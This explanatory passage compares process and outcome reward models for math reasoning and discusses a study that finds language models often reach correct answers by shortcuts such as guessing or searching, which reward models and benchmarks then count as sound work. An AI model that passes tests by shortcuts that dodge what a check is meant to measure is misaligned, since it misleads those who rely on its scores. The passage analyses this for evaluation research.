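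The mismatch is clearer with an ORM. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter ORM reached 68.9% in best-of-8, almost level with the best PRM, but its F1 on ProcessBench was 38.9, compared with 78.3 for the PRM.

Zhang and colleagues also suspect that tuning PRMs for best-of-N turns them into ORMs. Four of the PRMs they examined, including Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. When developers rank solutions by the minimum or product of the step scores, the final step in those responses has the most influence on the ranking. The training labels could explain this pattern as well as the tuning does. Math-Shepherd's PRM learned from Monte Carlo labels, which estimate the chance of reaching a right answer, and that chance is clearest once the answer has been written.

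### Right answers by shortcut

Even without wrong steps, a solution can reach the right answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula at the point where the problem calls for a derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shortcuts by having three models vote on each solution, with no model judging its own work. The models flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

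On the competition and expert problems combined, the share of correct answers that were flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 48.1%, ahead of Kimi-K3 at 46.9%. When the flagged answers were removed, Kimi-K3 led with 41.7% and GPT-5.5 fell to third with 38.0%. A best-of-N ranking of reward models on these problems could change in the same way, because it also counts the flagged answers as correct.

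The exact shares are uncertain. When experts labelled 300 of the solutions, the three judge models had missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But this holds only where shortcuts are common, because at those error rates the flagged share would exceed the true share whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions took a shortcut. The error rates must vary, since the judges flagged far fewer than 17% of the easy solutions, but the figures for the strongest models could be too high or too low.

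Whether a shortcut is a fault depends on what the score is for. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested the numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so the multiplication proves the answer. The shortcut doesn't matter to a user who only wants the primes, but it means that a benchmark intended to test number theory is testing something else.

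A PRM would be correct to pass every step of that search, and ProcessBench, which tests only for the first error, would record no error. To tell a legitimate search from a lucky guess, a scorer must identify what the solution was supposed to establish, and none of the tests described here directly measures that ability.
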